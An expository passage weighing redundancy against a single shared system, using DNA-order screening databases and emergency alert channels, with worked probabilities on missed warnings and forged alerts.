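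Splitting the DNA-screening database into several competing ones would divide the few experts who maintain it, and a company that picked one would miss whatever that one omitted. A shared database also lets everyone receive a correction at once. Companies can prepare for an outage by keeping a local copy, or hold orders until the service returns. An omission is more dangerous, because nobody notices it and the company cannot reliably recall DNA it has shipped. Customer checks and software that predicts what a sequence does can catch some of what the database misses. Both run on every order, so staff will notice if they stop working.

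The extra check takes up reviewers' time. If a company gets 100,000 harmless orders a year and each method wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, adding the second method raises false alarms from 100 to about 200. Without more reviewers, each flagged order would get about half as much attention. Reviewers should judge an order before they see what the other method found, which would reduce the shirking that Sagan describes.

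The case for diversity is strongest for alerts, because a late warning may be useless and radio can outlast the mobile network in a blackout. The fallback also needs a printed procedure with phone numbers, prewritten messages and the names of people who can approve them, because the online version may be unavailable. Staff can practice the procedure every month at little cost.

Each extra channel is also another way to send a false alert. In February 2013, hackers broke into a Montana television station's emergency alert equipment and broadcast a warning about zombies. Suppose each of two channels fails independently 2% of the time when officials need it, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of carrying a forged alert. Adding the second channel cuts the chance that a real warning reaches nobody from 2% to 0.04%, but doubles the chance of a forged alert to about 1% a year. Officials could tell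 people to believe only alerts that appear on both channels, but then a failure of either channel would block a real warning, about 4% of the time. It is better to secure each channel separately and let the public check an alert by phone or at a staffed place such as a fire station, because these precautions still work when one channel is down.
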